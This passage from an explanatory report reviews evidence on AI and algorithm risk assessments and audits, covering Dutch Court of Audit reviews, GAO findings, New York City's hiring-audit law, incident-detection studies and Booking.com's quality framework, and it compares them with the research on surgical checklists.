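After stopping the model, Amsterdam returned to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. The model's public register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still describes it as treating most groups more equally than the existing process and selecting applications better than staff.

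Lighthouse Reports relied on city officials for some of its evidence because data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The officials ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. When the officials reran parts of their own earlier analysis, they could not fully reproduce the results. The differences did not change the overall picture, but a checklist should include a check that someone else can repeat the tests from the saved data and code.

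### Audits of government assessments

Amsterdam based its risk management partly on a framework from the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy. The court developed the framework in 2021 and then used it to check nine algorithms the government was using. Three met all the basic requirements, according to the court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

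| Organisation | What the algorithm helps with | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Deciding who is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Sending traffic fines to the right person | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checking benefit payments | Met all requirements |
| Police | Predicting where and when incidents will occur | No check for bias |
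| Directorate-General for Migration | Checking whether migrants are already registered | No agreement with the supplier on who was responsible for what |
| National Office for Identity Data | Judging the quality of passport photos | No way to verify the results independently; no such agreement with the supplier; no data protection assessment |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Awarding Covid-19 support to businesses | Weak IT controls |
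| Benefits department of the tax authority | Awarding housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assessing state pension applications | Weak IT controls |

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Most of the faults it found are ordinary management failures, which an assessor could have found without any knowledge of machine learning. The court chose algorithms with a large impact or a high risk of misuse, so the pass rate of a third is not an estimate for the whole government. A pass also covers only basic controls, not the quality of the algorithm's decisions.

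Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) reports that the organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of these systems. For 35% of the systems in use, they didn't know whether the system met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set a goal. The court also warned that organisations have an incentive to classify a system as minimal risk, because fewer requirements then apply. The organisations supplied these figures themselves and had little reason to make their own record look worse.

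The court checked a single system much more thoroughly in *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, one of the May 2026 reports it published under its Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer. Dutch police use the system, iTrechter, to search data from number-plate cameras for patterns that suggest crime. The court assessed how the police handled 48 risks and found that they controlled most of them fully or partly. For example, a public prosecutor has to approve each search profile, and profiles expire after a year.

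But the police had never carried out the data protection assessment that the law requires for iTrechter. Their form for approving a profile did not ask whether they were allowed to use the data for that purpose, and it did not cover indirect discrimination. They also did not record what happened after the system flagged a car, so they could not tell how often officers followed up or found anything. A system can therefore do well on most of a long list while nobody knows if it is useful. (In Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026), the court also called for improvements to an algorithm that customs officers use for export controls.)

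The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar gaps in assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity. Federal agencies had to submit these assessments by January 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared all 17 with six activities that GAO considers necessary for a sound assessment, and found that none fully covered all six.

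All 17 assessments identified uses of AI, and 16 considered potential risks. But none measured both how likely a harm was and how serious it would be, and an agency can hardly rank its risks without both estimates. FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government’s AI risk assessments, watchdog says* also reports that seven agencies had partly linked their safeguards to specific risks and ten had not done so at all.

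One explanation is that the agencies had only 90 days. GAO also blamed the guidance from the Department of Homeland Security, which did not fully cover the six activities. An omission in a shared template can affect every assessment that uses it. The department issued a better template in August 2024, but it still didn't fully cover how to identify risks and their likelihood. GAO's recommendation to fix this was still open in February 2026, with a target date of 31 March 2027, because the government had paused the wider infrastructure policy for review.

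### New York City's hiring audit law

New York City went beyond self-assessment. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to select candidates have needed a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the official summary from the city's consumer and worker protection department (DCWP), employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, much like the comparison of shortlisted men and women in the legal section, but the law sets no minimum result.

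*Null Compliance* reports that 155 students, searching as if they were applying for jobs, found audits posted by 18 of 391 employers (5%) and notices posted by 13 (3%). Gerchick et al. (2025) later searched for all public audits up to November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit.

*Null Compliance* (2024) stresses that these figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such a tool. Others may have decided that the law doesn't apply to them. This is easy to do because the law covers only tools whose output replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gave the software's score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. An employer might also have had an audit and kept the results private.

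Nearly all the published audits in the students' sample reported ratios above 0.8, the threshold below which an American rule of thumb suggests possible discrimination. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may not be publishing them. Publishing a bad result could invite a discrimination claim, which may cost far more than the fine for not publishing. That fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for one continuing violation.

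The city did little to find out which explanation was right. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's summary. The auditors also made 12 test calls to check how the city handled complaints, and the city directed only three to the right place.

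The difference between 1 and 17 shows that a low number of recorded violations can reflect how the inspector works more than how well companies comply. The city agency has since agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's oversight of its own AI has also improved slowly. In August 2026, City & State (2026) reported that a follow-up by the Comptroller found the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 and still relied on its agencies to report their own systems.

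### Who notices when a system fails

Outsiders may be the first to notice failures if organisations often do assessments badly. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts revealed 456 of them (95%), and the organisations' own monitoring detected the other 24.

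The 95% figure suggests that when an AI failure becomes public, an outsider usually found it. A checklist should therefore include how people outside the organisation can report a problem and who has to respond. The figure can't be taken as the share of all AI failures that organisations miss, because the database consists of public reports, and a company that quickly finds and fixes a fault has little reason to tell anyone.

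The study's other results are much weaker. Mumtaz and colleagues report that 77.1% of incidents showed no evidence of the monitoring described in the EU AI Act, and that 99.6% showed no evidence of a data protection impact assessment. They used software to search incident reports and database entries for signs such as words about monitoring or notification. But a news story about a chatbot's dangerous advice will rarely mention an impact assessment, even if the company did one. The Act's monitoring duties for high-risk systems also did not yet apply to any of these incidents, so a missing sign of monitoring does not indicate a breach of the Act.

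Mumtaz and colleagues rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as fully or partly compliant with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the others, and conclude that internal monitoring may be the most useful single measure. The comparison is partly circular because they counted the way an incident came to light as one of the signs of compliance, so an organisation that detected its own failure scored better on monitoring almost by definition. The comparison can't show how useful monitoring is, though it may well be as useful as they think.

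Better evidence would need to include the failures that organisations catch themselves. Hospitals discuss such cases in morbidity and mortality meetings, where staff reconstruct what went wrong without blaming individuals. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose similar meetings for clinical AI, which would record the input, the output, what the clinician did and who will fix the problem. They also propose a scheme for classifying cases, but have tried it on only five illustrative ones. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but both had helped to design the scheme.

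### Inside Booking.com

A rare view from inside a company comes from Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg (2025), in *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality*. They work at Booking.com, the travel website, which runs hundreds of machine learning systems. Their checklist covers 25 attributes, from accuracy and fairness to documentation. Each counts as no gap (0 points), a small gap (1) or a large gap (2), and the quality score is:

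score = 100 × (1 − total gap points / (2 × number of attributes))

A system with five small gaps and three large ones has 11 gap points out of a possible 50, so it scores 78. A system whose only fault is that nobody has checked it for unfair bias scores 96. Because a system can score this high without that check, the company also uses five maturity levels, each with its own requirements. A system without a fairness check can't reach even the lowest. The most important systems have to reach level five, while experiments need only level one.

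Scores rose for all the systems in the voluntary rollout, and the checklist exposed a widespread lack of monitoring, which led the company to build a central monitoring service. But higher scores don't prove that the systems worked better. Teams knew what earned points, and department leaders received monthly reports comparing their scores with the company average. The teams had also volunteered, and there was no comparison group. Castelli and colleagues observed that old systems with low scores lost business value over time while those with high scores kept it, but they give no figures.

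The most convincing results came from experiments on real users. The assessments had revealed systems that nobody retrained regularly. Castelli and colleagues compared these with simple, cheap alternatives by showing each version to different customers. In most cases, the alternative did no worse. All these systems had once beaten a simple alternative, so they had probably deteriorated. Similar experiments on neglected older systems led the company to remove dozens of them, which improved some business results.

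One review also examined a model that suggested departure airports. When a data source failed, the model began recommending the same airport to everyone, the most popular one in its data. Three teams each owned part of the system, and the review found gaps in ownership and monitoring. Castelli and colleagues think closing these gaps could have revealed the fault sooner. That is plausible, but the review came after the failure, when it is easier to see which questions matter.

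### What surgery can teach

The evidence on whether checklists prevent harm is much stronger in surgery, because hospitals can count deaths and complications. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and checks that no sponge has been left inside.

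In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues published a study of eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. Many health systems then made the checklist compulsory.

In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues compared surgical outcomes at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist, covering more than 100,000 operations before and a similar number after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with a reduction of up to about a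 fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving in the eight hospitals.

Researchers have offered several explanations for the difference:

- **Use.** Ontario hospitals reported almost complete compliance, but a team can tick every box without stopping to talk. Nobody observed how the teams in the study used the checklist.
- **Support.** The eight hospitals had chosen to take part and had local leaders who trained the staff. In Ontario the checklist came with a government requirement, and training varied.
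- **Time.** Three months may be too short for surgical teams to change their habits.
- **Room for improvement.** Ontario's death rate was already low, and its hospitals may have been doing much of what the checklist required.
- **Overestimation in the first study.** The eight hospitals had no comparison group. Staff knew that researchers were watching them, and other improvements during the same period could have contributed.

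The two studies can't separate these explanations, and several are probably true at once. In a later Norwegian trial, researchers introduced the checklist in surgical departments one at a time, in random order, so that departments still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. This makes it less likely that the earlier benefit was only a general trend, although staff still knew when they were using the checklist.

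AI checklists face most of the same difficulties. Employers could treat the audit required by New York's law as paperwork, which makes the law similar to Ontario's requirement. Booking.com, by contrast, trained its teams and recruited enthusiastic staff to promote the checklist. But a surgical team uses the same list for thousands of similar operations and learns within days or weeks whether the patient recovered. An AI team may assess only a few very different systems a year and may never learn of some of the harm.

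A large company or government could still copy the Norwegian design by introducing a checklist in one department after another, in random order. People who don't know which departments use it would count serious failures in all of them. The count would have to include failures that staff caught before the public noticed. It would also help to record whether teams ran the tests or only ticked the boxes, because otherwise a disappointing result would be as hard to interpret as Ontario's.
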